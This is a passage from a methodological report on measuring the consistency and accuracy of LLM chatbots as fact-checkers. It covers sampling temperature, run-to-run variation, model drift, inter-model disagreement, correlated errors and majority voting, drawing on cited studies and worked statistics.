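The nine extra runs reduce the margin of error by less than one point. An unlimited number of runs would provide only as much information as 100 ÷ 0.8 = 125 independent verdicts. Treating the 1,000 verdicts from 100 claims as independent would give a margin of 3 points when the real one was almost 9, and a researcher could then mistake a chance difference between two models for a real one. Extra runs add less information when the checker is more consistent. They are worth paying for to measure consistency, but a researcher measuring accuracy should spend the money on more claims.

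Different claims can also be related. *Beyond Benchmarks* warns that its margins of error are probably too narrow because Lenz users often submit several claims about the same news event. Pavlíček and colleagues had a similar problem. Many of their Wikipedia claims were variants of one another, and their 100 FEVER claims came from only 43 families of related claims. To estimate the uncertainty, they repeatedly drew random samples of whole families, keeping variants of the same claim together. The same method works for repeated runs if the researcher samples whole claims, each with all its runs.

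### Comparing two complete tests

Researchers can use McNemar's test to assess whether a checker's accuracy has changed between two runs on the same claims, for example after the company updates the model. The test uses only the claims that the checker judged correctly in one run and incorrectly in the other. Claims it judged correctly both times, or incorrectly both times, give no information about which run was more accurate.

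Suppose an old version gets 70 of 100 claims right and a new version gets 76. The new version may have corrected six errors and made no new ones, or it may have corrected 18 and made 12 new ones. If the two versions were equally accurate, each changed result would be equally likely to be a correction or a new error. The probability of six changes all going the same way, in either direction, would then be 3%, while the probability of a split at least as uneven as 18 to 12 would be 36%. The six-point gain is therefore reasonably good evidence of an improvement in the first case and very weak evidence in the second.

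Pavlíček and colleagues ran a system twice on the same 293 claims with the same settings. With the small evidence stores, 20 verdicts differed between the runs, but the number of correct verdicts changed by only one on each of the three datasets because the gains and losses nearly cancelled out. The next table shows the two runs with the full evidence stores.

| Dataset | Accuracy, first execution | Accuracy, second execution | Wrong, then right | Right, then wrong | Probability under McNemar's test |
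|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FEVER | 62.0% | 66.0% | 4 | 0 | 0.13 |
| FEVER 2.0 | 57.0% | 51.6% | 2 | 7 | 0.18 |
| AVeriTeC | 36.0% | 38.0% | 5 | 3 | 0.73 |

None of the probabilities calculated from the counts is below 0.05, the usual limit for calling a difference significant. This is reassuring because nothing about the system had changed. A researcher who saw only the accuracy figures might have mistaken a four-point gain on FEVER for an improvement in the system.

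The test can miss real changes when there are few claims. Pavlíček and colleagues calculate that if ten claims change between right and wrong, at least nine must change in the same direction for the result to be significant. With 20 such claims, the split must be at least 15 to 5, and with 30, at least 21 to 9. A non-significant result on 100 claims therefore can't rule out a change of several percentage points.

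McNemar's test is also a poor measure of consistency. Across the three datasets, 11 claims went from wrong to right and 10 from right to wrong, so the test shows no sign of a change in accuracy. Yet 32 of the 293 verdicts changed, and the test does not count the roughly one-third of those that went from one wrong verdict to another.

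## How often verdicts change when the question is repeated, and why

A chatbot can give different verdicts on the same claim even if the user changes nothing. The model generates its words partly at random, and the computers that run it don't always calculate exactly the same numbers. Over days or weeks, the search results and the model may also change. The way the user asks affects the verdict too, sometimes more than chance does.

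### Sampling and temperature

Before a model writes a label such as "half true", it gives each possible label a score. It converts the scores into probabilities with a formula that includes the temperature, the setting that controls how random the choice is:

probability of a label = e^(its score ÷ temperature) ÷ sum of e^(score ÷ temperature) over all labels

Suppose a model can choose from only three labels, with invented scores of 2.0 for "mostly false", 1.6 for "half true" and 0.5 for "false". At temperature 1, the three terms are e^2.0 = 7.39, e^1.6 = 4.95 and e^0.5 = 1.65, which add up to 13.99. The probability of "mostly false" is 7.39 ÷ 13.99, or 53%. At temperature 0.5, the formula doubles every score and so doubles the gaps between them, which raises the probability of "mostly false" to 67%.

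The chance that two runs give the same verdict is the sum of the squared probabilities of the verdicts, which at temperature 1 is 0.53² + 0.35² + 0.12² = 0.42.

| Temperature | "Mostly false" | "Half true" | "False" | Two runs agree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 53% | 35% | 12% | 42% |
| 0.5 | 67% | 30% | 3% | 54% |
| 0.1 | 98% | 2% | 0% | 96% |

A lower temperature makes a checker more consistent whether or not its most likely label is correct. If the reference verdict is "half true" but the checker's most likely label is different, the checker could match the reference in 35% of runs at temperature 1 but in only 2% at temperature 0.1.

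Chance has the most effect on claims for which two labels have similar scores. If "mostly false" had a score of 5.0 instead of 2.0, the wider gap would make two runs agree 92% of the time even at temperature 1. Warren's claim about electricity bills could well be one with similar scores, because it attached a real figure to the wrong quantity.

The example assumes that the model writes the label first. Many chatbots write an explanation or reasoning steps before the verdict, and chance affects every word of it. One run on Warren's claim might begin with wholesale prices and another with the rise in household bills. By the time it reaches the verdict, the model may give one label a probability of nearly 100% in each run, but the label may differ between the two. A researcher who looked only at that probability would then underestimate how much the verdicts vary.

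Programmers can often set the temperature through an API, but app users usually can't. In *Stochastic lies*, an audit of three chatbots, Makhortykh, Sydorova and colleagues (2024) note that companies often choose a temperature above zero, since fully predictable answers are arguably less engaging. Tests at a low temperature may therefore make a chatbot look more consistent than it is for its users.

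### Why temperature zero does not guarantee the same answer

Models sometimes give different answers to identical requests even at temperature zero, where they always take the token with the highest score and so should give the same answer each time. Vasilyev (2026), in *Robustness of Chatbot LLM Judgments of Presidential Actions and Hypothetical Reforms*, cites 2025 work by Atıl and colleagues in which repeated API requests at temperature zero produced different answers, and accuracy varied by up to 15% between runs.

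One cause is rounding. Computers store most numbers with limited precision, so the order in which they add numbers can change the last digit of the sum. In standard computer arithmetic, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 comes to 0.6000000000000001, but 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) comes to 0.6. A language model performs billions of such operations for each token.

Companies usually process requests from several users together, in a batch, because this uses the hardware more efficiently. The size of the batch can change how the hardware groups its additions, so the same question can produce slightly different scores depending on how many other people are using the service.

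These rounding differences matter only when two tokens are almost tied, but a long answer offers many chances for a tie. Suppose that rounding changes the choice of one token in 1,000. In an answer of 500 tokens, the chance of at least one change is 1 − 0.999^500, or about 39%. After the first change, the model continues from a different word, so the rest of the answer may differ too. Some of these changes will alter the verdict, though most will not.

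Besides rounding, a server's reuse of stored work from earlier prompts may cause verdicts to change. Pavlíček and colleagues suspected this when identical requests got different verdicts in their tests. They did not isolate the cause, but they saw less variation when a single copy of the model handled all the requests.

Vziatysheva and Makhortykh (2024), in *Take (No) Chances*, measured how much verdicts still vary at temperature zero. They put three claims about migration and unemployment in Switzerland to five open-weights models through a cloud service. They worded each claim in ten ways and submitted each version ten times to each model, which gave 1,493 usable verdicts. On average, a model gave the same verdict in 99% of its runs of a prompt. Gemma, Llama and Qwen never changed their verdict when a prompt was repeated, while WizardLM and Mixtral sometimes did.

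Some models were consistently wrong. One of the three claims, that nearly half of all unemployed people in Switzerland are foreigners, was true, but Gemma, Llama and Qwen called it false every time. Only Mixtral, one of the two models that changed their verdicts, often called it true, in 46% of its answers.

### Asking the same question again at once

The largest repeated-run test concerns business research rather than politics. *Unstable Intelligence* (Cicek, Ulu and colleagues, 2025) used 719 hypotheses from 127 articles in marketing and management journals. The researchers asked ChatGPT ten times, with the same prompt, whether each hypothesis was true or false, and compared its answers with the articles' findings. They used GPT-3.5 in 2024 and GPT-5 mini in 2025.

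| | GPT-3.5, 2024 | GPT-5 mini, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Right in all ten runs | 66.3% | 72.9% |
| Wrong in all ten runs | 13.9% | 13.9% |
| Verdict changed at least once | 19.8% | 13.2% |
| Average accuracy | 76.5% | 80% |

ChatGPT gave the same verdict in all ten runs for 86.8% of the hypotheses. It was right every time on about 73% and wrong every time on 13.9%. News reports, such as SciTechDaily's, misread the 73% as the share of all cases in which ChatGPT was consistent.

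Verdicts on some hypotheses split evenly. "There were several cases where there were five true, five false," Cicek said in Washington State University's *AI gets a D*. Still, repeating the question would have exposed only a minority of the errors. GPT-5 mini was wrong in 20% of its answers, and about 70% of these wrong answers were on hypotheses it got wrong in every run.

GPT-5 mini's consistency also comes partly from a strong tendency to answer "true". It was right on only 16.4% of the hypotheses that the research had not supported. Since it was right on 80% overall, at least 76% of the hypotheses must have been supported. A program that always answered "true" would therefore have scored at least 76% and been perfectly consistent. Most claims in political fact-checks are false, and a model that leans towards "true" on hypotheses from published research may behave differently on them.

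GPT-5 was usually less consistent on the 84 false health claims used by Ghafoor and colleagues, even with a temperature of 0.1 and only three runs. Its runs agreed on 71% to 95% of the claims, depending on the instructions and evidence, and on 79% when it was given no evidence. Claude Opus 4.7's runs agreed on 86% to 100%.

Newer models still fail occasionally on questions they can answer. *Humanity's First Exam* (2026), a benchmark from Google DeepMind, has 544 prompts, in 136 families of four, that set tasks people find easy. It measures how consistently a model succeeds when the prompts are repeated or slightly changed. According to Rojas's *An AI reliability test scored one chatbot at over 92 percent* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra did best, with perfect answers on 92.4% of the families. When one success in several attempts was enough, the top twelve models scored between 99.3% and 100%.

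The models could therefore solve nearly all of these tasks but did not always do so. These results don't translate directly into a rate for fact-checking, because the failures were concentrated in basic visual perception, which a written claim about the economy doesn't test.

In October 2023, Makhortykh and colleagues tested Perplexity, Google Bard and Bing Chat with 28 questions they had written about Russian disinformation on the war in Ukraine. These chatbots no longer exist in the form tested. Four people put every question to each chatbot at about the same time, from the same university network and in a new chat each time. The researchers scored each of the 336 outputs as a full match with an expert answer, a partial match, no match or no response.

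Between any two of the four repeats, a chatbot's scores differed on as few as 3% of the questions (Perplexity) and as many as 53% (Bing Chat). In one repeat, Bard denied that Ukraine had committed genocide in Donbas, and in another it treated this as a realistic possibility. But all three chatbots consistently rejected the claims that Nazis rule Ukraine and that Ukraine had developed biological weapons to attack Russia.

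The 53% overstates how often the verdict reversed, because it includes changes between a full and a partial match. Some of the variation may also come from the scoring, since the two people who scored the answers had good but imperfect agreement on a sample (Cohen's kappa of 0.78) before they settled their differences. Personalisation is unlikely to explain most of the rest, because Makhortykh and colleagues controlled for location and chat history.

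The repeated tests of GPT-5 and later models described here used business hypotheses, health claims and easy tasks, so they don't show how often a current chatbot changes its verdict on a politician's statement. The 2023 audit doesn't show this either, because its chatbots ran on older models (GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Google's PaLM).

### Wording and information about the user

Changing the instructions can alter verdicts much more than repeating the question does. When GPT-5 read the full scientific studies, it labelled 33% of the false claims used by Ghafoor and colleagues as incorrect with short instructions and 75% with detailed fact-checking instructions. Most of the difference came from abstentions, as 47% of its answers were "not enough information" with the short instructions, compared with 10% with the detailed ones. Its consistency between runs hardly changed, at 71% and 73%, so repeated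 runs alone would not have revealed the effect.

Those two sets of instructions differed in substance as well as style. Simple rewording probably matters less. Vasilyev cites 2024 research by Moore and colleagues in which models' answers were fairly consistent across paraphrases, formats and languages, though less so on controversial topics. This is only partly reassuring, because political claims are often controversial.

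A question can also include information about the person asking. Vziatysheva and Makhortykh's ten versions of each claim included a plain question and questions in which the user claimed to be a journalist writing about migration or a voter deciding on a Swiss referendum proposal. Other versions added a general opinion about migration.

| Version of the question | Correct verdicts |
|---|---|
| Plain question | 66.7% |
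| With an opinion or general statement | 56.9% |
| From a journalist | 53.7% |
| From a voter | 68.4% |

The low score for journalists surprised the researchers, who had expected a professional role to improve the answers. They suggest that the voter's questions got better answers because they named the proposal, which pointed the models to relevant information. Mixtral changed the most, getting all three claims right on the plain question but falling to 52% accuracy when the question came from a journalist.

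These differences are weaker evidence than they appear. Vziatysheva and Makhortykh report a statistically significant gap between the journalist's and the plain version, but their test treated ten nearly identical repeats as separate observations. If each combination of model, claim and wording is counted once, the plain question got 10 of 15 results correct and the journalist's about 24 of 45. A gap of that size could easily be due to chance, and all the results depend on just three claims.

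Political opinions in the question made little difference to accuracy. The models were correct 62.9% of the time when the question leaned right, 60.7% when it leaned left and 58.3% when it was neutral. These gaps were not significant even by the researchers' own test.

Chatbots that store notes from earlier conversations may have much more information about a user than their profession. In *Consistency AI*, Banyas, Sharma and colleagues (2025) tested whether such details change the facts a model presents. They asked 19 models, including GPT-5's chat version, for five facts on each of 15 topics, such as vaccines, tariffs and the job market. They repeated each request 100 times, each time with a description of a different invented person that included details such as age, sex, education and occupation.

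A program then converted each answer into a list of numbers that represents its meaning and compared the lists for every pair of people. The similarity score would be 1 if all the answers meant the same. The models' average scores ranged from 0.79 for an older Mistral model to 0.91 for Grok-3, with GPT-5 at 0.88. Among topics, the average was lowest for the job market (0.79) and highest for the leaders of the G7 countries (0.90).

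A model can get a low score without giving anyone false information, because there are many more than five true facts about the job market. Google's small Gemma 3 model told one person that older workers' participation in the labour force was rising steadily, and another that it had dropped during the pandemic and was now recovering. Banyas and colleagues treat these statements as contradictory, but they could both be true of different periods. The program also couldn't detect a false statement that the model gave to everyone, because it compared the answers only with one another.

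The scores also don't show how much of the difference came from the user descriptions. The models ran at their default temperature, so their answers would have varied somewhat even if the same person had asked 100 times. Measuring the effect of the user's identity would require comparing the variation between users with the variation when one user repeats the question. The study is good evidence that different users can receive different selections of facts, but weak evidence that models tailor the selection to the user.

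Models sometimes failed to answer a request at first but answered it on a later attempt. Of 28,500 requests, 1,111 got no valid response in the first round, even though the program retried each failed request up to ten times. Further attempts reduced this number to 108. Questions about the Israeli-Palestinian conflict, a sensitive subject, accounted for 78.7% of the missing responses, which suggests that technical faults were not the only cause.

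### Asking again on another day

When someone repeats a question a day or a month later, the causes of immediate variation still apply, and the verdict can also change for other reasons. A search may return pages that did not exist before. The company may have updated the model, changed its hidden instructions or sent the question to a different version.

Some of these changes are desirable. Grok corrected several of its answers once a fact-check or community note was available, and a checker that kept its old answer would have been more consistent but wrong. The correct answer can also change, for example when a government changes a benefit rate. Anyone testing consistency over time therefore has to establish the right answer for each day the question was asked.

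In October 2026, Full Fact's *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday* reported on a benchmark in which the charity's fact-checkers and data scientists asked leading AI models the same questions every day for ten weeks. For the first report, they scored by hand the repeated answers to 22 questions, which ranged from simple facts to disputed subjects such as voter ID and support for asylum seekers. The benchmark is separate from the charity's test of chatbots before and after it published fact-checks.

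Full Fact scores the answers on accuracy, transparency, timeliness, consistency and civic responsibility. Consistency means giving materially the same answer over time and when the wording changes, so the score does not separate the two effects. An answer can be wrong one day and right the next, as the report's title indicates. Many answers were accurate, and none repeated the central misinformation behind the more sensitive questions. Clear failures of consistency occurred "in a handful of cases", including one in which a model abandoned a coherent answer.

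Other errors could recur every day for ten weeks without making a chatbot's answers inconsistent. Some chatbots presented outdated information as current, and several gave a single answer to questions on which the rules differ between England, Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland.

Asking a model the same question once a day can't show why its answer changed from one day to the next. The developer may have updated the model, or the model may have given a different answer by chance. Separating these explanations requires asking at least twice on the same day, to measure how much the answers vary when little else has changed.

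Vasilyev asked five chatbot configurations the same questions twice a day from September 13 to October 12, 2026: Mistral's Vibe, Google's Gemini Flash 3.6, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5, and Claude Opus 5 at two levels of effort. He used their ordinary interfaces and started a fresh temporary chat each time. Each chatbot scored the long-term effect on the United States of 40 actions by the Obama, Trump and Biden administrations, from −5 to +5, and scored 15 hypothetical reforms from 1 to 5.

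These scores are judgements more than factual verdicts. Evidence can inform a view on whether a policy deserves +2 or +3, but there is no reference verdict to check the score against, so the study measures only the stability of the answers, not their accuracy. Its 16,500 scores are also not all independent, because each response contained scores for a whole list of actions or reforms.

| Comparison of scores for the same presidential action | Average difference, in points |
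|---|---|
| Same chatbot, same day, identical prompt | 0.27–0.39 (Mistral 0.55) |
| Same chatbot, 25 days apart | 0.46–0.62 (Mistral about 1.0) |
| Different chatbots, same day | 0.67–0.88 (the two Opus settings 0.38) |

On average, 94% of the scores for an action were within one point of its median. Two runs on the same day put an action on opposite sides of zero in less than 1% of pairs for the Claude configurations, 2.3% for Mistral and almost 4% for Gemini. But a few actions had very unstable scores. Across all the chatbots and days, for example, expanded parole and asylum admissions got a positive score in 54% of responses, a negative one in 29% and zero in the rest.

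Scores from consecutive days differed by 0.08 to 0.20 points more than scores from the same day. One day's news can hardly explain this, since most of the actions were years old. Vasilyev thinks the order of the questions affected the scores, because he shuffled the list each day but kept the same order for both of that day's runs. As the gap between runs widened from one day to 25, the difference grew by only another 0.06 to 0.14 points for every configuration except Mistral.

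Mistral's scores moved further because the company replaced the system. On September 27, the interface that Vasilyev used changed, and its incognito mode became "Temporary chat". Mistral's comments on the actions became almost three times as long. Its average score, ignoring plus and minus signs, fell from 3.2 to 2.5 points, and its average stated confidence fell from 4.05 to 2.92 on a five-point scale. The new system was also more consistent, with the average difference between its two daily runs falling from 0.66 to 0.46 points. Mistral had announced that it was moving users to a new version in phases, but a user might have noticed little more than the incognito mode's new name.

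The second change affected Claude Sonnet 5 and was not visible in the interface. Each day Vasilyev asked the Claude models when their knowledge ended. Sonnet usually answered January 2026, but on six days in September it answered August 2026. On those six days its comments were about 16% longer, and it rated the reforms as less beneficial and less contested. On one day in the middle of this period it answered January again, and its comment length and contestedness ratings also returned to normal. A model's statement about its own training is unreliable evidence by itself, but this one changed together with Sonnet's other answers, so Anthropic was probably serving a different version under the same name. Sonnet's scores for the presidential actions changed little.

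The third change, which had no such clue, occurred on five days between September 15 and 21, when both settings of Claude Opus 5 gave more neutral scores. At the higher effort setting, 14.3% of the actions scored zero on those days, compared with 2.5% on the other days before September 22. Words of doubt such as "uncertain" became about twice as common in the comments. The scores returned to normal on September 22, when Anthropic released Opus 5.5, although Vasilyev continued to use Opus 5.

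He identified the five unusual days by looking at the scores, which makes it easier to mistake chance for a pattern, so he also compared all the days before the release with all the days after it. Eleven of the 12 measures still differed significantly. The two effort settings had also moved together throughout the month, so the cause was probably something they shared. Anthropic's published instructions for the model had not changed since July, and the cause is unknown.

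Vasilyev cites earlier work by Cen and colleagues that found similar shifts. They queried 12 models almost daily during the 2024 American election season and found both gradual drift and sudden changes, only some of which coincided with known updates. A person who asked Opus 5 about a policy on September 21 and again on September 22 might have received two noticeably different answers, even though the chatbot's name, interface and published instructions were the same.

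## Agreement between different models and the value of voting

A user who doubts a chatbot's verdict can ask another chatbot to check the same claim. If the verdicts differ, at least one is probably wrong. If they agree, the agreement is weaker evidence when the two chatbots tend to make the same mistakes.

### Five models on 997 claims

*Beyond Benchmarks*, a study by the claim-rating website Lenz, compares five models on 1,000 claims that Lenz users had submitted since May 2026. The models were Claude Fable 5, GPT-5.6-Sol, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Perplexity's Sonar Deep Research and Grok 4.5, all with web search. Each model received the claim in neutral wording, the date, and five labels with short definitions (True, Mostly True, Mixed, Mostly False and False). It had to write a few sentences of reasoning, choose a label without the option to abstain, and state its confidence from 1 to 10.

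Claude Fable 5 returned no usable answer for 145 claims, so the researchers gave those to Claude Opus 4.8. Three claims still had no verdict, which left 997. The data date from July 2026.

| Largest distance between two verdicts | Claims | Share |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (all five agree) | 365 | 37% |
| 1 (such as True and Mostly True) | 400 | 40% |
| 2 (such as True and Mixed) | 123 | 12% |
| 3 (such as True and Mostly False) | 75 | 8% |
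| 4 (True and False) | 34 | 3% |

The models' verdicts differed on 63% of the claims, and on 23% at least two verdicts were two or more steps apart. Ordinal alpha was 0.77, which by convention allows only tentative conclusions. On the 173 political claims, the figures were 66% and 25%, but there were too few claims to distinguish politics from the average. Verdicts differed most often on health claims (75% and 30%) and least often on history claims (54% and 13%).

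On average, two of the models chose the same label for about 63% of the claims. Gemini and Grok agreed most often (76%) and Gemini and Sonar least often (49%). Grok and Sonar agreed on 53%, almost exactly as often as the Grok and Perplexity bots on X did. Some of this disagreement comes from differences in how the models used the scale. Gemini chose True or False for 83% of the claims and Sonar for about 43%, so their labels would often have differed even if their assessments of the facts had been the same.

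The study's lead author, Kosta Jordanov, is chief executive of Lenz, which runs a fact-checking platform. The company has an interest in showing that a single general-purpose model is not enough. The study used no human verdicts, so it measures how often the models agree and does not measure their accuracy.

### Whether disagreement proves error

The researchers still treat disagreement as a lower bound on error. They argue that each claim has exactly one label that is correct, or at least closest to correct, so when two models differ, at least one must be wrong. Even if the most common verdict was always correct, at least one model was wrong on 63% of the claims, at least two on 39% and at least three on 11%. That makes at least 1,130 wrong verdicts out of 4,985, or 23%.

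Critics had already disputed the premise in May, when one of the study's authors, under the username kostaj (2026), presented the first version on the technology forum Hacker News in *Disagreement among frontier LLMs on real-world fact-checks*. That version used the labels True, Mostly True, Misleading and False without defining them. One commenter noted that a statement can be both true and misleading. Another found that the models had split between True and Mostly True on the claim that incomplete forms are "among the most common reasons" for rejected Egyptian visa applications, although the two labels mean much the same for such a claim.

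Others objected that the models could not answer "unknown". Three of the five had no web search, yet they had to rate a claim about a drone attack on Moscow that month. The author kostaj replied that the team had tried an "abstain" label but dropped it because some models seemed to use it to avoid hard questions.

The July version defines its labels, replaces Misleading with Mixed and Mostly False, and gives every model web search. The share of claims that one model called True and another False fell from 21% to 3%. The models and claims also changed, so it is unclear how much of the fall came from the better instructions.

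It is still doubtful that two neighbouring labels can't both be correct, because nothing fixes where "accurate" ends and "largely accurate with minor caveats" begins. If both can be acceptable, we can be sure of an error only in the 232 claims where the verdicts are two or more steps apart. The minimum share of wrong verdicts then drops from 23% to just under 5%. Disagreement does show that these models make errors, but that minimum depends mostly on how strictly one reads the labels.

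Even wide disagreement between models can come from an ambiguous claim. One claim was that the US Senate had approved a resolution halting American hostilities against Iran. Claude Fable 5 and Gemini rated it True, GPT-5.6-Sol and Sonar rated it Mostly False, and Grok rated it False. Some models may have judged whether the Senate approved the resolution, which is a matter of record, and others whether it halted hostilities, which a resolution passed only by the Senate may not do.

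### Separating differences between models from chance

Each model answered only once, so some of the disagreement may be run-to-run variation. Five runs of a single model that returns its usual verdict 90% of the time would include at least one dissent on 41% of claims. A Hacker News commenter called the lack of repeated runs a fatal error, and kostaj promised to include them in the next version. The July version still has one run per model and lists this as a limitation. The researchers set the temperature to zero where they could, which reduces the variation but may not remove it.

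To separate the two causes, researchers would have to ask every model about the same claims at least twice, on the same day and with the same settings, then compare how often two runs of the same model disagree and how often different models disagree. Different models disagreed on about 37% of the Lenz claims. If two runs of the same model disagreed on 20%, more than half of the 37% would occur even without changing models. If they disagreed on only 5%, most of it would come from differences between the models.

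The second run can be limited to a random sample of claims. Repeating 200 claims with all five models would take 1,000 extra requests and would estimate each model's run-to-run agreement to within about six points. Vasilyev's test of chatbots on presidential actions used such a design, and its scores differed roughly twice as much between chatbots as between two runs of the same chatbot.

### Stated confidence as a warning sign

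The models were nearly always confident. They gave 76% of their answers a confidence score of 9 or 10, and their average scores ranged from 8.2 for Claude Fable 5 to 9.5 for Gemini. They agreed less on confidence (an alpha of 0.44) than on verdicts, so a high score from one model is weak evidence that the others would agree.

The lowest of the five scores is more informative. The middle row of this table follows from the study's totals.

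| Lowest confidence of any model | Claims | At least one dissent | Two or more steps apart |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–6 | 149 | 86% | 54% |
| 7–8 | 397 | about 86% | about 35% |
| 9–10 | 451 | 36% | 3% |

A newsroom could have a person check every claim on which any model's confidence was 6 or lower. In the Lenz data, this rule would cover 15% of the claims but catch only about a third of the wide disagreements. Raising the threshold to 8 would catch about 94% of them but require checking 55% of all claims. The study has no reference verdicts, so we don't know how many wrong verdicts either rule would catch.

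The low scores came mostly from one model. Claude Fable 5 (or its substitute) scored 121 claims at 6 or lower, whereas GPT-5.6-Sol scored four that low. Gemini gave 24 claims a score of 1 and every other claim at least 8. A rule based on these scores may therefore work for one model and be useless for another.

Confidence also depends on the label. The models gave confidence scores of 9 or 10 to 92% of their True verdicts but only 46% of their Mixed ones. A low score may reflect a partly true claim that is hard to place on the scale, rather than low confidence in the evidence.

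### Five models on Trump's claims

For a 2025 commentary in the Washington Post, Sonnenfeld, Henriques and Tian of the Yale School of Management asked ChatGPT, Claude, Grok, Gemini and Perplexity 20 questions, mostly about claims that President Trump had often repeated. Most of the models rejected his position on every question, and all five firmly rejected it on 15. ChatGPT and Grok, for example, rejected the claim that 21 million illegal immigrants had entered the country under President Biden. Sonnenfeld and colleagues called the systems "completely independent" and compared their method to a check for inter-rater reliability. They concluded that either the president was wrong or the technology was a failure.

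There is a good case for treating such agreement as evidence. The models come from competing companies, and Grok's owner, Elon Musk, had backed Trump's election campaign. If a claim is equally likely to be true or false and each model is independently right 70% of the time, five rejections are 0.7⁵ ÷ 0.3⁵, or about 69, times as likely when the claim is false as when it is true. After five rejections, the probability that the claim is false would be about 99%. A shared source need not weaken this conclusion, because five models relying on the same accurate border statistics would all be right.

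But the calculation fails if the models tend to be wrong about the same claims. They learned from much of the same text, and their searches can return the same articles, so one error in those articles can lead five models to the wrong verdict. Full Fact found, for example, that ChatGPT, Grok and Gemini 2.5 Pro all called the fake picture of a Ryanair plane real.

Another weakness is that some questions asked for a judgement instead of a fact, such as whether the rioters of January 6, 2021 were "patriots" or "heroes". The models also rejected every Trump claim on the list, so the test couldn't show whether they would have accepted a true one. They may well have been right about most of these claims. But on the claim about 21 million immigrants, the border figures that Grok cited are better evidence than the number of models that agreed.

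### How often models share errors

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared 71 models' answers to 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Choosing at random among the three wrong options would have produced 33%. Models from the same company shared more errors, but accurate models shared many even across companies. Some of the overlap may come from the questions, because one wrong option is often more tempting than the others.

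Forecasts show a similar pattern. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.77 between the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions. Among human forecasters, the correlation is typically 0.1 to 0.3.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, converted such correlations into a number of independent votes. Nine models from seven companies judged whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. The average correlation between the models' errors was 0.391. Under the formula for effective sample size, with models in place of runs, the nine models were worth 9 ÷ (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.2 independent votes. At this correlation, adding more models could not raise the figure above 2.6. Five models would be worth about two votes, and in the example above, two independent rejections make it 84% likely that the claim is false,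 not 99%.

The correlation may differ for political claims. Kohli also counted an answer as wrong if it differed from the majority answer of 100 annotators, and deliberately included many items on which the annotators disagreed. Some of the shared "errors" may therefore be defensible readings that most annotators did not choose.

It seems natural to choose models from different families, meaning groups of related models, usually from one developer. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, explain why this may help little. If two models accept false claims at rates *p*₁ and *p*₂, and their errors have a correlation of *ρ*, the share of false claims that both accept is:

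*p*₁*p*₂ + *ρ* × √(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)) × √(*p*₂(1 − *p*₂))

Suppose two models each accept 20% of false claims. If their errors were independent, both would accept 4% of them. When researchers predicted verdicts from the internal activity of 15 open-weights models, the average correlation between models' errors was 0.36 within model families and 0.26 across them. Those correlations would raise joint acceptance to 9.8% and 8.2%. Actual joint acceptance was 9.8% within families and 8.9% across them, and with another method of reading the internal activity, it was slightly higher across families than within them. A more accurate second model would therefore often help more than one from a different family.

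Pavlíček and colleagues found that models' errors overlapped strongly in fact-checking itself. Two of the larger models they tested, from the Qwen and Gemma families, were both wrong on 124 claims and gave the same wrong verdict on 115 of them. Many of these shared errors were probably abstentions, since both models often declined to give a verdict even when they had enough evidence. A vote between them would have produced the same unnecessary abstentions.

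### When a majority vote helps

Voting can combine answers from several models or from several runs of one model. Its appeal comes from a theorem that the French mathematician Condorcet published in 1785. If voters choose independently between two answers, and each is right more than half the time, the majority is right more often than a single voter. If each is right less than half the time, the majority is right less often than a single voter.

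| Voters | Each right 70% of the time | Each right 40% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% | 40% |
| 3 | 78% | 35% |
| 5 | 84% | 32% |
| 9 | 90% | 27% |

If five models are each right on 70% of claims and err independently, the majority is right on 84% of them, because the chances of exactly three, four and five correct votes are 31%, 36% and 17%. Shared errors reduce the gain. Suppose that on half of the claims all five models rely on the same article and are right or wrong together, while on the other half they err independently. The majority would then be right on 0.5 × 70% + 0.5 × 84% = 77% of the claims.

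Voting over repeated runs of a single model can do worse than that. If a model is right in every run on half of the claims and in 40% of runs on the rest, its average accuracy is 70%, as before. A vote of five runs leaves accuracy on the first half unchanged but lowers it to 32% on the second, for an overall accuracy of 66%. Voting helps only on claims where the model gives the correct verdict most often.

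With more than two labels, a correct verdict can win with less than half of the votes if the wrong votes are split among the other labels. But sometimes no label gets a majority, as on 11% of the Lenz claims.

A developer can require more than a bare majority and abstain otherwise. *Increasing LLM response trustworthiness using voting ensembles* (2025) sets out the trade-off, in which a stricter rule gives fewer but more trustworthy answers. For five independent runs, each right 70% of the time, and two possible verdicts, it looks like this:

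| Votes required | Claims with a verdict | Verdicts that are correct |
|---|---|---|
| 3 of 5 | 100% | 84% |
| 4 of 5 | 56% | 94% |
| 5 of 5 | 17% | 99% |

Real models fall short of these figures. In Kohli's main test, all nine models agreed on 319 of 1,000 items, and 90.9% of those answers were correct. If the models' errors had been independent, 99.99% would have been correct. Majority votes on all 1,000 items were 72.0% accurate, barely better than the best single model at 71.8%. In two further tests, the majority was 6.5 and 2.5 percentage points less accurate than the best model.

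Agreement between repeated answers from one model can be even less reliable. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) reports that in one part of a large test, repeated answers to difficult science questions agreed strongly in 77% of cases, and the agreed answer was wrong in 48% of those.

### Fact-checkers that vote or merge runs

In the companion study by Pavlíček and colleagues, a vote of five answers got ten more of the 300 claims right than a small model's single answer. The five answers were based on the same evidence, presented in different orders. The vote corrected 17 wrong verdicts and changed seven correct ones to wrong, and the true gain could be anywhere from 0.3 to 6.7 percentage points. All five answers were identical on 200 claims, where more votes would probably have made little difference.

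In an earlier test by the same group, which used retrieved web pages, voting did not improve accuracy. A vote over eight verdicts was right on 48 of 100 claims and a single verdict on 50, a difference that could easily be chance. The vote also took eight times as many model calls. Voting can do little for a model that is right only half the time, and repeating the judgement cannot supply evidence that the search missed.

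Other systems merge the findings of several runs before choosing a verdict. *When Roles Fail* (Dietrich, 2026) describes TRUST, a program that assesses political statements. Gemini 2.5 Flash checks each statement five times, and Mistral Large combines the results, keeping any fact or contradiction that appears in at least two runs.

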